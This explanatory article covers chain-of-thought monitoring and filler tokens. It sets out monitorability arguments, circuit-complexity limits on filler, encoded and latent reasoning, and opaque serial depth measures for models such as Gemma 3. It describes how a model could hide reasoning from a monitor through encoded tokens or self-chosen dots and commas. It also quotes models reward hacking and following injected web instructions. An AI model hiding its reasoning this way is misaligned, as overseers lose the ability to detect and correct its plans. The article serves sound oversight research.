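# Do filler tokens undermine chain-of-thought monitoring?

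## Chain-of-thought monitoring, filler tokens and the question between them

Chain-of-thought monitoring is a way of overseeing an AI language model by reading its chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning it writes before it answers. A CoT monitor, which may be a person or a second AI system, flags signs of harmful intent or behaviour. Filler tokens are pieces of text with no bearing on the problem, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 300, placed between a question and its answer. Some models get more questions right with filler than without it, although a reader can't learn from the filler how the model reached its answer. Researchers therefore use filler to test how much a CoT monitor can miss.

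*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) opens with an example in which a model must recall the atomic numbers of iridium (77) and bromine (35) and add them. The instructions allow only a number as the answer, so the model cannot write out any working, and it gets the sum wrong. When a row of dots follows the question, it correctly answers 112. The dots do not depend on the question, and would be the same if it asked for the last letter of a capital city.

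The example somewhat overstates the effect. Brauer and colleagues gave 1,500 questions of this kind to DeepSeek V3, a large model whose weights anyone can download. Adding 50 dots raised its accuracy only from 21.1 to 24.1 percent, though it gained much more on other tasks. Still, when a model gets a question wrong if it answers immediately but right after 50 dots, the dots have changed what it computes, and no one can tell how by reading them.

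### What happens at a dot

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. At each token's position, the model holds a vector, a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers reads and updates one after another. This changing vector is called the residual stream. DeepSeek V3 has about 60 layers and vectors of 7,168 numbers. A forward pass is one run of the text through all the layers. It produces a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. The model then picks one token, adds it to the text and starts the next pass.

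Attention is the part of each layer that lets a position take in information from earlier positions, but not later ones. At every layer, each position produces a key, which helps determine how much weight later positions give it, and a value, which is the content it passes on. The model stores both in the KV cache so that later positions can use them without recomputing them.

When a dot follows a question, all 60 layers run at the dot's position, just as they would at a word. Attention can bring in information from the question, the layers can process it, and the position where the answer forms can then retrieve the result through the dot's keys and values. A reader who explained this in a comment on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, inferred that filler at the very start of the prompt should not help, because it cannot attend to a question that comes later. Brauer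 and colleagues tried filler before the question on their tasks and found no gain.

The case for CoT monitoring rests largely on a restriction in the same wiring. Information moves up the layers and forward along the text, but not back down to lower layers. Suppose the model has worked out the number 77 by layer 40 at the third dot. Later positions can use it only from layer 41 onwards, which leaves some 20 layers to work with it. If the model instead writes "77" as a token, the number enters the next forward pass at the first layer, so every layer can use it. A fixed row of dots cannot carry the number back to the first layer, because the dots are the same whatever the model has worked out. This is the intuition behind the result in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) that filler gives a model room for more steps in parallel, but not for a longer chain of steps in which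 each needs the one before.

### What a monitor reads, and why it might work

Chains of thought came into use because they made models better at hard problems, and their use for oversight was a by-product. At first, users had to ask for the reasoning, and models were under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless in it as in anything else they wrote. Developers train reasoning models differently, using reinforcement learning (trial and reward) to make them reason at length before they act or answer. In the simplest version, the reward depends only on the final result, so training does not directly punish anything in the reasoning.

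Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, saw an opportunity for safety in this. Their position paper has 41 authors, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. They point out that a chain of thought under such training may, and often does, contain things that would lose reward if they appeared in the final output, including an intent to misbehave. Models have written "Let's hack" when exploiting a flaw in their reward, and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to" when following malicious instructions on a web page. An automated monitor can flag such a passage, and the developer can then block the response, substitute a safer action or look more closely. In his talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, based on the paper, Korbak calls this luck. He recalls that ten years earlier,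 researchers expected AI agents to reason in high-dimensional vector spaces, where an overseer could judge their behaviour but not see their goals or plans.

Chain-of-thought monitoring depends on monitorability, which is how well a reader of the chain of thought can predict or detect the important properties of the model's behaviour. This doesn't require a complete record of how the model reached its answer. Korbak and colleagues concede that chains of thought are incomplete, but they think an incomplete one can still reveal a plan.

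They offer two reasons to expect monitorability, under the headings "Necessity to think out loud" and "Propensity to think out loud".

The necessity argument rests on the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading models. Hard tasks require working memory to keep intermediate results for later use, and in a transformer any long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through written tokens at some point. So on sufficiently difficult tasks a model "must use chain of thought as a form of working memory". Korbak and colleagues add a second claim, that "by default, humans can understand this chain of thought", and call the pair the externalized reasoning property. The first claim follows from the architecture, while the second is an observation about models that have learned from vast amounts of human text and tend to keep using words as people do. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge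 that nothing in the architecture stops a model from giving its tokens meanings of its own.

Even if both halves hold, they are not enough for a monitor to rely on. The property guarantees only that *some* of the reasoning appears in the text. The incriminating part might be short enough for the model to complete within its layers, while the harmless part is written out. Monitoring also depends on whether the worst things a model could do are hard enough to require written reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think many of them probably are, particularly those that require planning ahead while avoiding detection, but they leave the question open and expect some dangerous actions to take little reasoning.

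Propensity is the weaker reason that monitoring works. Models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to, and this tendency helps a monitor for as long as it lasts. In his talk, Korbak adds that models often fail to keep information out of their chain of thought when told to. The paper describes monitoring that depends on this tendency as "not generally robust", and says it is unknown how much of the success of CoT monitors so far comes from necessity and how much from propensity. A monitor that catches a model considering an easy hack has benefited from this tendency, so the catch is poor evidence that the model would have to write the plan down if it had a reason not to.

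### The threats on the list

Korbak and colleagues then name four ways in which monitorability could decline. First, more reinforcement learning could make the text less legible, since a reward for right answers gives the model no incentive to keep its reasoning readable. Second, developers could supervise the chain of thought directly. If they reward reasoning for being short, inoffensive or in a certain style, they may get text that fits the reward but no longer reflects how the model decides. Third, training that improves final answers may indirectly change the reasoning too, because the same weights produce both, and because human raters who see the reasoning may let it influence their ratings. Fourth, novel architectures could carry out long reasoning in internal vectors without needing to put any of it into words. In his talk, Korbak describes this as probably the most worrying of the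 four.

All four are changes to how developers train or build models. Filler does not fit the list well, because adding dots leaves the model and its weights unchanged. The paper comes closest to discussing filler in its section on limitations. There it warns that as models become capable of more complex reasoning in their activations (the internal vectors), fewer tasks will require them to write their reasoning out. Filler uplift, the gain in accuracy from filler when a model may not write out its reasoning, is one way to measure how much of this unwritten reasoning models can already do. The paper also warns that future models that understand their situation may suppress or deliberately obscure their reasoning.

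### Fixed filler, encoded reasoning and latent reasoning

Discussions of hidden reasoning often run together three things that work differently and call for different evidence.

The dots are fixed filler, which Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, define as a sequence that is the same for every question. They tried 17 kinds, including the digits of pi, Fibonacci numbers and lists of animals. A list of animals is readable, but it counts as filler because the same list would appear before any problem, so it cannot contain any part of the solution. It may still lead the model to answer in a different way, so Baherwani and colleagues do not attribute every gain to extra computation. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, got similar gains by repeating the maths problem several times. The repeats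 fall outside the strict definition because they concern the problem, but they contain no step of the solution, so a monitor learns nothing from them.

In encoded reasoning, the tokens the model chooses carry intermediate results in a form that a reader does not recognise. Suppose a model used the word "maple" to stand for 77. Because the choice of word depends on what the model has worked out, the word takes the result back to the first layer, exactly as a written "77" would. A long chain of steps still passes through text, as the necessity argument says it must, but this gives no protection because the reader does not recognise the steps. According to Baherwani and colleagues, Roger and Greenblatt showed in 2023 that developers can train models to encode reasoning steps in ordinary-looking text.

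In latent reasoning, the model passes internal vectors instead of tokens from one step to the next. A 2024 design by Hao and colleagues, for example, feeds the last vector of one step directly back in as the next input. This also returns each result to the bottom of the stack, so the chain can grow long, but the intermediate steps produce no text.

A filler experiment cannot show that a model hides meanings in its text, and the limits on what filler can do are no reason to think a model that reasons in vectors instead of text is similarly limited. Filler helps some existing models without special training, but it is easy to spot. A monitor can at least flag 300 dots before a risky action, while text with a hidden meaning may give no such warning.

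Whether tokens are filler or encode information also depends on who writes them. In the experiments described so far, the researchers supplied the filler. If a model produced its own dots, their number could vary with what it had computed and so carry information. Baherwani and colleagues distinguish model-generated filler from filler they insert, on the grounds that the two are open to different selection effects.

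### The question in two parts

Pfau and colleagues warned early on that models could use filler tokens to reason without oversight. Common methods for correcting a model's behavior, from human ratings to automated attacks that probe for bad answers, rely on the tokens it outputs, and reasoning done across filler tokens isn't visible there. At the time, this was mostly a concern about the future. Sachan (2023), in *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, had found no benefit for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2, and Pfau and colleagues had to train small models specially before filler helped. They cautioned against assuming that larger models would also fail to benefit, and by the end of 2025 Greenblatt was reporting gains in many recent models without any such training.

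How much a model can compute without readable text is a question of ability. The answer depends on the architecture, how much the model can do within one forward pass and how much filler adds. Theory and tests that forbid written reasoning can partly answer it. The more a model can compute without readable text, the weaker Korbak and colleagues' argument from necessity becomes.

The other part of the question is whether models will come to use filler tokens this way. The answer bears on the argument from propensity and on the second half of the externalized reasoning property, the claim that people can understand what models write. An experiment in which a researcher inserts the dots provides little evidence about this, however large the gain. Baherwani and colleagues do not claim that filler lets a model evade a monitor in a realistic case of misbehaviour, but they expect developers to push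 models towards reasoning that stays out of the output, for commercial reasons. Short outputs are cheaper to serve, buyers compare models on how well they answer without reasoning, and competitors cannot copy reasoning they cannot see.

For a monitor to miss a serious plan, a model must be able to carry out the part that would reveal it without readable text, and must actually do so. These conditions don't always occur together. A model might be capable of a lot of hidden computation and still write out its reasoning by default, or it might be capable of very little and write text that no longer means what a reader thinks it means.

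## Why filler tokens add parallel computation but not longer chains of steps

Results inside a transformer never move back down to lower layers, so the number of layers limits how long a chain of dependent steps can get. A grid can show this limit, with a column for each token position and a row for each layer, starting with the first layer at the bottom. The cell in row 20 of column five takes input only from row 19 of columns one to five.

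Any route from the question to the answer climbs one row with every step, so in a model with 60 layers it has at most 60 steps. Now put 100 fixed filler tokens between the question and the answer. The grid gains 100 columns of 60 cells each, which makes 6,000 more layer computations. Many new routes run through those columns, but none of them is longer than the old ones, because the grid still has 60 rows. (Each layer performs several operations in sequence, so the count in single operations is higher, but filler doesn't change that count either.)

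Hardware can also process all 100 filler positions at the same time, row by row, because the filler doesn't depend on anything the model computes. The hardware needs 60 rounds whether there are 100 dots or none. This would be impossible if processing each dot required the finished result of the dot before it. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, are interested in filler, which they call padding, for this reason. A chain of thought is slow because the model has to finish each token before it can start the next, and padding adds computation without that delay.

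A token of written reasoning, by contrast, enters the next column at the bottom. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, describe this as resetting the depth of the intermediate result to zero. A hundred written tokens take about 6,000 layer computations, the same as 100 dots, but the model can string those computations into a single chain of about 6,000 steps, since the work at each position can start from the result of the one before. With dots, the extra computation can only run in parallel.

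### A task that extra width solves

Pfau and colleagues wanted a task on which parallel computation would make a clear difference, so they chose one called 3SUM. The model sees a list of inputs, each a few digits long, and has to say whether any three of them have digits that add up to a multiple of 10 in every position. The inputs 123, 456 and 531 qualify, because 1 + 4 + 5, 2 + 5 + 3 and 3 + 6 + 1 all equal 10.

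A list of twelve inputs contains 220 triples, and an attention layer compares positions two at a time, so a shallow model can't easily check every triple for one that sums to zero. With filler dots, the model can use a separate dot for each of the 66 pairs. One layer computes the pair's sum at each dot, and the next layer compares that sum with the inputs to find a third that would bring the total to zero. The model then checks at the answer position whether any dot has a match. This method takes only a few sequential steps, and no dot's computation depends on another dot's result.

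Pfau and colleagues trained small four-layer, 34-million-parameter models from scratch on 10 million examples. On lists of six three-digit inputs, the models could learn the task with or without filler. On lists of twelve, they reached 100 percent accuracy with filler and 66 percent without, which Pfau and colleagues describe as near random. The models without filler did worse even though they trained for five times as many steps.

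They also tested whether the model was using the dots to compute its answer. They took a model trained on fourteen inputs and 184 dots, froze everything except its last attention layer, and retrained that layer to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose as they allowed more dots, and reached 98 percent with 60 percent of them. That is close to what we would expect if the model used the pairing method, since fourteen inputs make 91 pairs, about half the number of dots. On an easier version that a model can solve without filler, 2 percent of the dots were enough for a perfect score.

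Filler helps in a different way on a second task. The model counts pairs that add up to zero, but the experimenters shift all the digits by amounts that only the last input token reveals. No position can attend to later tokens, so the model processes the digits without knowing the shift. Filler placed after the last input token, here the shifted input repeated with dots in between, gives the model extra positions where it can undo the shift. The best of five runs scored 93.6 percent with filler, 78.7 percent without it and 95.1 percent with a written chain of thought. Pfau and colleagues compare this to a long document with a question at the end. Merrill and Sabharwal prove more generally that a model whose positions attend only backwards can reproduce one whose positions all attend to the whole input, given filler as long as the input times the number of layers.

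It was hard to train a model to do this. In the successful 3SUM runs, half of the training examples had the sums of the pairs written out where the dots would go, which showed the model the method it had to carry out silently over the dots. A model trained on dots alone reached only about 71 percent accuracy, no better than without filler. Pfau and colleagues also tried written examples closer to how a person might work, in which the solver checks the second digits of a triple only if the first digits add up to zero. In eight of nine runs, these examples didn't improve performance on dots, and the ninth model barely used the dots. Each step in such a procedure depends on the last, so a model can't do the steps in parallel across the dots.

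Pfau and colleagues thought large models would start using filler if ordinary text contained enough examples of work that can be done in parallel, but they left open whether it does. Greenblatt later reported gains in models without special training, which suggests that learning to use filler is less difficult than it appeared from the 3SUM runs.

### What fixed filler can compute at most

An experiment can show that filler helps with one task. To draw conclusions about all tasks, theorists compare transformers with circuits, as Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in their survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. A circuit here is a network of simple gates that each take in zeros and ones and output a zero or a one. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output.

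TC0 is the class of problems that matters most for filler tokens. A problem is in TC0 if circuits can solve it with a depth that stays the same however long the input gets, and a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square. The gates can compute NOT, as well as AND, OR and majority (whether more than half of the inputs are ones) over any number of inputs. TC0 problems can therefore be solved in a fixed number of steps if enough simple operations run in parallel at each step. Adding up a long column of whole numbers is one example.

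A transformer fits this description because its number of layers doesn't grow with the input. Theorists can replace each layer with a few layers of gates, which puts the model in TC0 if its numbers have moderate precision. Pfau and colleagues point out that the model stays in TC0 even with fixed filler. The circuit's size grows as a power of the total length, so if the filler's length grows as a power of the input's length, the circuit's size does too, and its depth doesn't change.

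That gives an upper limit. Merrill and Sabharwal settled an open question by proving that transformers with filler can reach it and solve *everything* in TC0. Their proof can be read as a generalisation of the 3SUM method. It uses a 1990 result that every problem in TC0 can be written as a logical formula about positions in the input, with phrases such as "there is a position *i*", "for every position *j*" and "for most pairs of positions". With *k* variables and an input of length *n*, there are *n*^*k* ways to assign positions to the variables. Merrill and Sabharwal give each assignment its own filler token. Every token first evaluates the innermost part of the formula for its own assignment. Each further layer then evaluates one more level of the formula, using attention to measure the fraction of relevant tokens for which the level below is true. The formula has a fixed number of levels,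 so a fixed number of layers is enough. Transformers of fixed depth with this much padding therefore solve exactly the problems in TC0.

3SUM has three variables when written as a formula, so this general recipe would use 12³ = 1,728 tokens for twelve inputs. The pairing method uses far fewer because attention handles the third variable.

The proof relies on a simplified kind of attention, which averages only the highest-scoring positions, and on numbers whose precision grows slowly with the input. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) shows that the type of attention makes no difference, and neither does the size of the vectors, as long as each position has enough bits to distinguish it from the others. Precision does matter, because if every number has a fixed number of bits, padded transformers solve only AC0, which is TC0 without majority gates.

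The reason is that computing a majority requires counting. In a list of 1,001 inputs, going from 500 ones to 501 changes the average by only about a thousandth. This difference shrinks as the list grows, and with a fixed number of bits, rounding eventually erases it. Parity, the question of whether a list contains an odd number of ones, is a standard example of a problem in TC0 but not in AC0. Real models typically compute with 16- or 32-bit numbers regardless of input length, so a strict reading would put them in AC0.

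*Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) gives the first proof that transformers sometimes need filler to solve these problems, which the results above don't show. With limited precision and fairly small vectors, transformers without filler can solve only some of the problems in AC0, but with filler they can solve all of them. London and Kanade also trained two-layer models that learned parity with filler but appeared unable to learn it without filler. For transformers with growing precision, it is still a conjecture that those without filler can't solve every problem in TC0, and Svete and colleagues state it with a proviso about an unsolved question in circuit theory.

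### What written reasoning adds, and what remains unproved

Li and colleagues prove that a transformer of fixed depth that writes *T* tokens before it answers can compute anything that a circuit of *T* gates can, however deep the circuit is. In their construction, each token is the output of one gate, and the model's position vectors specify how the gates are connected. At each step, attention fetches the values of the two gates that feed the next one, and the layers compute its output. A circuit that is 10,000 gates deep takes 10,000 tokens and no additional layers.

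How much a chain of thought adds depends on its length. According to results collected by Kolaitis and Sengupta, a transformer whose chain can grow as a power of the input's length can solve exactly the problems in PTIME. An ordinary computer can solve these problems in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Merrill and Sabharwal found in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) that a chain about as long as the input already helps with sequential problems, while one that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length adds little. Li and colleagues explain why a transformer with such a short chain is still limited to TC0. If the model makes *T* choices between two symbols, there are 2^*T* possible chains (1,024 for ten choices), and a circuit can try them all in parallel and keep the consistent one.

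So the theoretical gap between filler and written reasoning is the gap between TC0 and PTIME. Theorists generally believe that PTIME is much larger, but nobody has proved that the two differ, and Kolaitis and Sengupta list the question as open. If the two classes were equal, every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time would have a wide, shallow solution, and enough filler could in principle replace a long chain of thought.

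With fixed precision, however, the gap between filler and chain of thought is proven. A transformer with filler tokens stays in AC0 and so cannot compute parity, whereas one that writes out its steps can do so by recording after each bit whether the count of ones is odd or even. Korbak and colleagues cite Li and colleagues for the claim that chain of thought makes a transformer "strictly more powerful". That claim holds without further assumptions for fixed precision, but with growing precision it depends on a conjecture.

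The limit of 60 dependent layers follows from how the layers are connected. But outside the fixed-precision case, no one has proved that PTIME contains problems that shallow, parallel computation cannot solve.

Li and colleagues also use their theory to explain an older experiment by Wei and colleagues (2022), in which a model that wrote only dots did no better than one that answered directly. On their account, dots don't help because they don't reset the depth. But the same reasoning would wrongly predict that dots don't help on 3SUM, where they raised accuracy from 66 to 100 percent without resetting the depth. The lack of resets explains filler's failure only on tasks that need a longer chain of steps.

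### Tasks that only look serial

It can be hard to tell whether a task needs a longer chain of steps. Suppose someone lays out five cards and swaps two of them, then another two, and so on 1,000 times. One person following the swaps in order would need 1,000 steps to find the final order, but a team could divide the work. Two swaps in a row amount to a single rearrangement of the five cards, and the team can work out that rearrangement without knowing the order of the cards at that point. They could combine the 1,000 swaps into 500 rearrangements in the first round, those into 250 in the second, and so on until one is left. Ten rounds are enough, because each round halves the number and 2^10 = 1,024.

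*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) describes how a transformer could do this with one layer per round, using the fact that *a*₀*a*₁*a*₂*a*₃ is the same as (*a*₀*a*₁)(*a*₂*a*₃). Each position would hold the combined effect of two moves after the first layer, four after the second, and 1,024 after the tenth, using ten of the model's 60 layers. The method works because a rearrangement of five cards is always a list of five places, whether it stands for one swap or 500, so the combined steps never become harder to store or apply.

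Li and colleagues also use rearrangements of five objects as one of their main examples of an "inherently serial" problem. In complexity theory, the term only means that the number of rounds must grow as the input gets longer. An increase from ten rounds for 1,000 swaps to twenty for a million counts as growth, but twenty rounds fit easily within a model with 60 layers. (Even the claim that the rounds must grow rests on an unproved assumption, that the complexity class TC0 is smaller than another called NC1.) In Li and colleagues' experiments, small transformers that had to answer directly mostly stayed at around 20 percent accuracy on this task, the rate expected from guessing among five options, while models that wrote out each intermediate arrangement could learn it. Those models were shallow, so the results don't show that a deep model would need to write anything out.

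Repeated squaring is a better candidate for a truly serial task. Each step squares the previous result and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. Starting from 3 and dividing by 391, the sequence runs 3, 9, 81, 305, 358. Combining two squarings into one operation, raising to the fourth power, saves nothing, because the obvious way to raise a number to the fourth power is to square it twice. When the divisor is the product of two large primes that the solver doesn't know, there is no known way to do 1,000 squarings in far fewer than 1,000 rounds, and some cryptography depends on this.

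If the solver knows the primes, there is a shortcut. Squaring 1,000 times means raising the starting number to the power 2^1000, and modulo a prime divisor *p*, the powers repeat in a cycle whose length divides *p* − 1. The solver therefore needs only the remainder of 2^1000 after division by *p* − 1, and the calculation takes a few dozen multiplications. Li and colleagues used prime divisors below 1,000 in their experiment, and acknowledge that this setup doesn't exactly meet the conditions under which the problem is thought to be hard. Their transformers still struggled to learn the task without written steps. A model's failure at a task without a chain of thought is therefore weak evidence that the task has no shortcut.

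Another of Li and colleagues' tasks is to compute the output of a given circuit, in which each gate's output depends on the values of earlier gates. A fast parallel method for all such circuits would yield one for every problem in PTIME, which most theorists believe is impossible.

This matters for the necessity argument because people do much of their planning and checking one step at a time, but that doesn't show that a model has to. A long plan might consist of many small decisions that a model can make in parallel and then combine, as with the cards, or it might be more like repeated squaring, where each step needs the result of the one before.

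### From every input length to one particular model

The circuit results apply as inputs grow without limit, but any particular model has a fixed number of layers and a maximum input length. For inputs of limited length, TC0 rules nothing out, because a large enough circuit of fixed depth could contain a table of all the answers.

Graph connectivity is the problem of deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network. Pfau and colleagues give it as an example of a problem that filler tokens can't be expected to make solvable. The belief that it can't be solved in a fixed number of rounds is an assumption. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) notes that, in a standard model of parallel computing, all known methods for sparse networks seem to need a number of rounds that grows with the logarithm of the number of points, and that researchers now assume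 this limit when deriving other results.

But logarithms grow slowly. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer with *d* layers can solve the problem for any network of up to 2^((*d* − 20)/2) points. With 60 layers, the limit is 2^20, or about a million points. A 60-layer model could therefore solve this problem, which is supposed to be beyond the reach of filler, for any network likely to appear in a prompt.

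Depth isn't the only limit. In their padding paper, Merrill and Sabharwal give a method for connectivity that needs padding that grows with the cube of the input. For 64 points it needs 262,144 tokens, which would fill the context window of about 256,000 tokens that Kolaitis and Sengupta give as a realistic example. For a million points it needs 10^18. The theory allows padding to grow as any fixed power of the input. Other methods may need less padding, but this one would fill the context window long before it ran out of layers.

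Training also doesn't always find weights that perform a computation, even when such weights exist. Pfau and colleagues discuss a published estimate that a transformer with 10 million parameters should be able to solve 3SUM without filler for lists of up to 10,000 inputs. They call the estimate loose and unrealistic. Their own model was more than three times as large, and without filler it failed on lists of twelve. Kolaitis and Sengupta call linking the formal results to the behaviour of trained models a central challenge for the field.

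In theory, filler tokens should help most when the work splits into many independent pieces, or when the question comes after the material it concerns. They shouldn't help a model complete a chain of steps that has no shortcut and is longer than the model's layers allow. Measurement is needed to find that limit for a given model and to see whether the model comes close to it.

### When the model chooses the filler

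All of these limits assume that the filler is fixed in advance. If the model instead writes its own filler, choosing a dot or a comma at each position, each symbol can carry one bit of what the model has computed back to the first layer, just as an encoded word would.

A serial chain of any length needs only one bit per token. In Li and colleagues' proof, each written token has to hold the output of a single gate, which is a zero or a one. The proof doesn't require the two symbols to mean anything to a reader, so they could be a dot and a comma. By writing enough of them, a model could carry out any computation that it could with a long chain of thought, and the text would look meaningless to a reader.

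A token can carry more information when the model has more symbols to choose from. A vocabulary of 129,000 tokens allows up to about 17 bits per token, because 2^17 is 131,072. That would be more than enough to encode the atomic number of iridium in a single token that doesn't look like a number. In practice the figure would usually be lower, because a token carries no information if the model would have written it whatever it had computed, and text that has to read like normal English leaves fewer options at each point. A row of dots carries very little if the model can choose only its length. If it can write 0 to 100 dots, there are 101 possible lengths, so the entire row can carry just under 7 bits.

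Even a short row of chosen symbols may not be harmless, because it could let a model compute in a much longer chain of steps. If a 60-layer model chooses between a dot and a comma ten times, its longest chain could grow from 60 layers to 660. Very short chains of thought don't take a transformer beyond TC0, but that result assumes that a circuit can try all the possible rows in parallel. A real model can't replace the ten choices this way, because it would need 1,024 copies of itself.

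The architecture therefore limits the chain of steps only when the text can't vary with what the model has computed, and a reader can't judge this from how empty the text looks. A developer could restore the limit by replacing the model's dots and commas with an unbroken row of dots before it answers. If accuracy then fell, the choice of symbols had probably been helping the model reach its answers. Li and colleagues' proof shows only that some weights would let a transformer compute this way, not that training would find them.

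## How long a computation can stay out of the text

The number of layers gives only a rough idea of how many steps a model can run in sequence between one written token and the next. The definition of a layer is unclear, and an attention layer involves more sequential steps than a simple linear one. The layer count is also of little use for models that run the same layers several times or pass vectors from token to token. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, Google DeepMind, 2026) counts single operations instead. Its measure, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest chain of dependent operations that a system can run without passing through a readable intermediate step.

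### From circuits to opaque serial depth

The measure treats a model as a circuit of simple gates. Unlike the gates in TC0 circuits, these work on ordinary numbers and take at most two inputs. A gate might add two numbers, multiply them, pick the larger one, or apply a function to a single number. Adding eight numbers therefore takes three rounds, because each round adds them in pairs and halves the list. In general, adding *n* numbers takes log₂(*n*) rounds, rounded up.

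Many circuits can compute the same function *f* as a given network, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the network's depth as that of the shallowest one, measured along its longest path:

Depth(*f*) = min over circuits *C* of [max over paths *P* in *C* of Length(*P*)]

A circuit counts only if its size grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of parameters (the weights set in training). Without this limit, a huge table of answers to every possible input could replace a network that works through a long chain of steps.

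Someone then marks the nodes in the circuit that a person can read. In an ordinary language model, these are the tokens of the prompt, the chain of thought and the answer. A search follows every path from each readable node to the next and adds up the operations along it. The largest total is the opaque serial depth. A model that writes 10,000 tokens may run a very long chain of operations overall, but its opaque serial depth is only the depth of the forward pass that produces a single token.

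Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate how to count depth with a small network that has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and sets the result to zero if it is negative, which takes two sequential operations. Each neuron in the second layer multiplies four numbers by weights in parallel (one operation), adds the results in two rounds (two operations) and sets a negative sum to zero (one operation), for a total of four. The output also multiplies and adds but skips the last operation, so it takes three. The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

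With 1,000 neurons in each hidden layer instead of four, the network would do about a million multiplications instead of 24, but its depth would rise only to 25, because adding 1,000 numbers takes ten rounds. If a person could read the outputs of the first hidden layer in the original network, its opaque serial depth would drop from 9 to 7, the number of steps from there to the output.

### Gemma 3 and a thousand extra dots

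Nobody has a practical way to find the shallowest circuit for a large model. But any circuit that computes the same function gives an upper limit on its depth, and the model's own sequence of operations is one such circuit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated limits for Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from Google. A language model did much of the arithmetic, and people checked it. *T* is the number of tokens.

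| Model | Layers | Upper limit on opaque serial depth | Limit at maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,370 + 8·log₂(*T*) | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,036 + 10·log₂(*T*) | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,482 + 16·log₂(*T*) | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,322 + 20·log₂(*T*) | 11,662 |

The logarithm comes from attention, which combines information from many positions using two long sums. One sum is used to scale the attention weights so that they add up to one, and the other adds up the weighted values. In the 27B model, only ten layers attend to the whole text, while the other 52 attend to a fixed number of recent tokens. Two sums in each of those ten layers give the 20 in the formula.

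Adding 1,000 dots to a prompt of 1,000 tokens raises the 27B model's limit from a chain of about 11,521 single operations to one of 11,541. That is an increase of 0.2 percent, and the 20 extra operations only add up longer lists. Going from 1,000 tokens to 128,000 adds 140 operations. If the model instead wrote 1,000 tokens of its own, it could link 1,000 forward passes into a chain of up to 11.5 million operations, but a token would appear in the text after every 11,500 or so.

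Brown-Cohen and colleagues also released a program that calculates a limit from a model's code in seconds. Its limits for Gemma 3 are about 28 percent higher than the manual ones because it misses savings such as folding an added constant into the sum before it. They tried the program on a mixture-of-experts model, which has many alternative sets of weights in each layer and uses only a few for each token. The limit was 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. They concluded that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower. However, their test model also had fewer layers than Gemma (28 compared with 48) and narrower vectors, and they calculated its limit for a text of only 512 tokens.

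Later figures from the same program show the opposite. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) reports a limit of 21,235 for Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, and 13,750 for the larger Gemma 4 31B, which does not use that design. The program's limits may be looser for one design than for the other, so neither comparison settles which is deeper.

### Redwood Research's rule for readable text

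The result depends heavily on which points someone marks as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues have no precise rule for choosing them. They suggest checking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from what appears at that point, or looking at how strongly training pulled the model away from ordinary human writing. They think current reasoning models still learn to use language mainly by imitation.

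Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, offer a definite rule. Their paper, from Redwood Research, accepts a model's tokens as readable under three conditions:

- The model started out imitating material that people understand, such as text, code or images, and its tokens began as samples of such material.
- Virtually every token it can output got its meaning from that early training, or has a meaning that people assigned to it, such as "end of text".
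- Developers have not changed the model so that it treats the tokens as another kind of data, for instance as a code for its internal vectors.

Sheffield and colleagues also require that training not backpropagate through the tokens as if they were continuous quantities. They call the resulting measure NLS depth. Under this rule, ordinary reinforcement learning never changes a token's status, even if it turns the chain of thought into gibberish. They accept this so that a company can calculate the depth from its plans before training the model.

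The two measures also count operations differently. In NLS depth, a gate can compute any function of two 32-bit values, so it can do in one step what takes several gates in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' circuits. Figures from the two measures therefore can't be compared.

For a standard transformer with *L* layers, vectors of *d* numbers and a text of *S* tokens, Sheffield and colleagues give an approximate formula, in which ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up:

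NLS depth ≈ *L* · (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17)

With 60 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, the depth is 60 × 86 = 5,160. Doubling the length of the text raises the depth to 5,220, and doubling the width of the vectors instead raises it to 5,400. Doubling the number of layers doubles the depth.

Developers have mostly made models larger in ways that add little depth. Sheffield and colleagues found that NLS depth in open-weight models has grown slowly in recent years. It has increased roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters a model uses per token, so doubling the depth takes about sixteen times as many parameters. If computing power for training keeps growing fivefold each year and developers keep dividing it between model size and data as they have so far, depth would double every three to four years. No open-weight model that reasons in text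 exceeds an NLS depth of 17,000.

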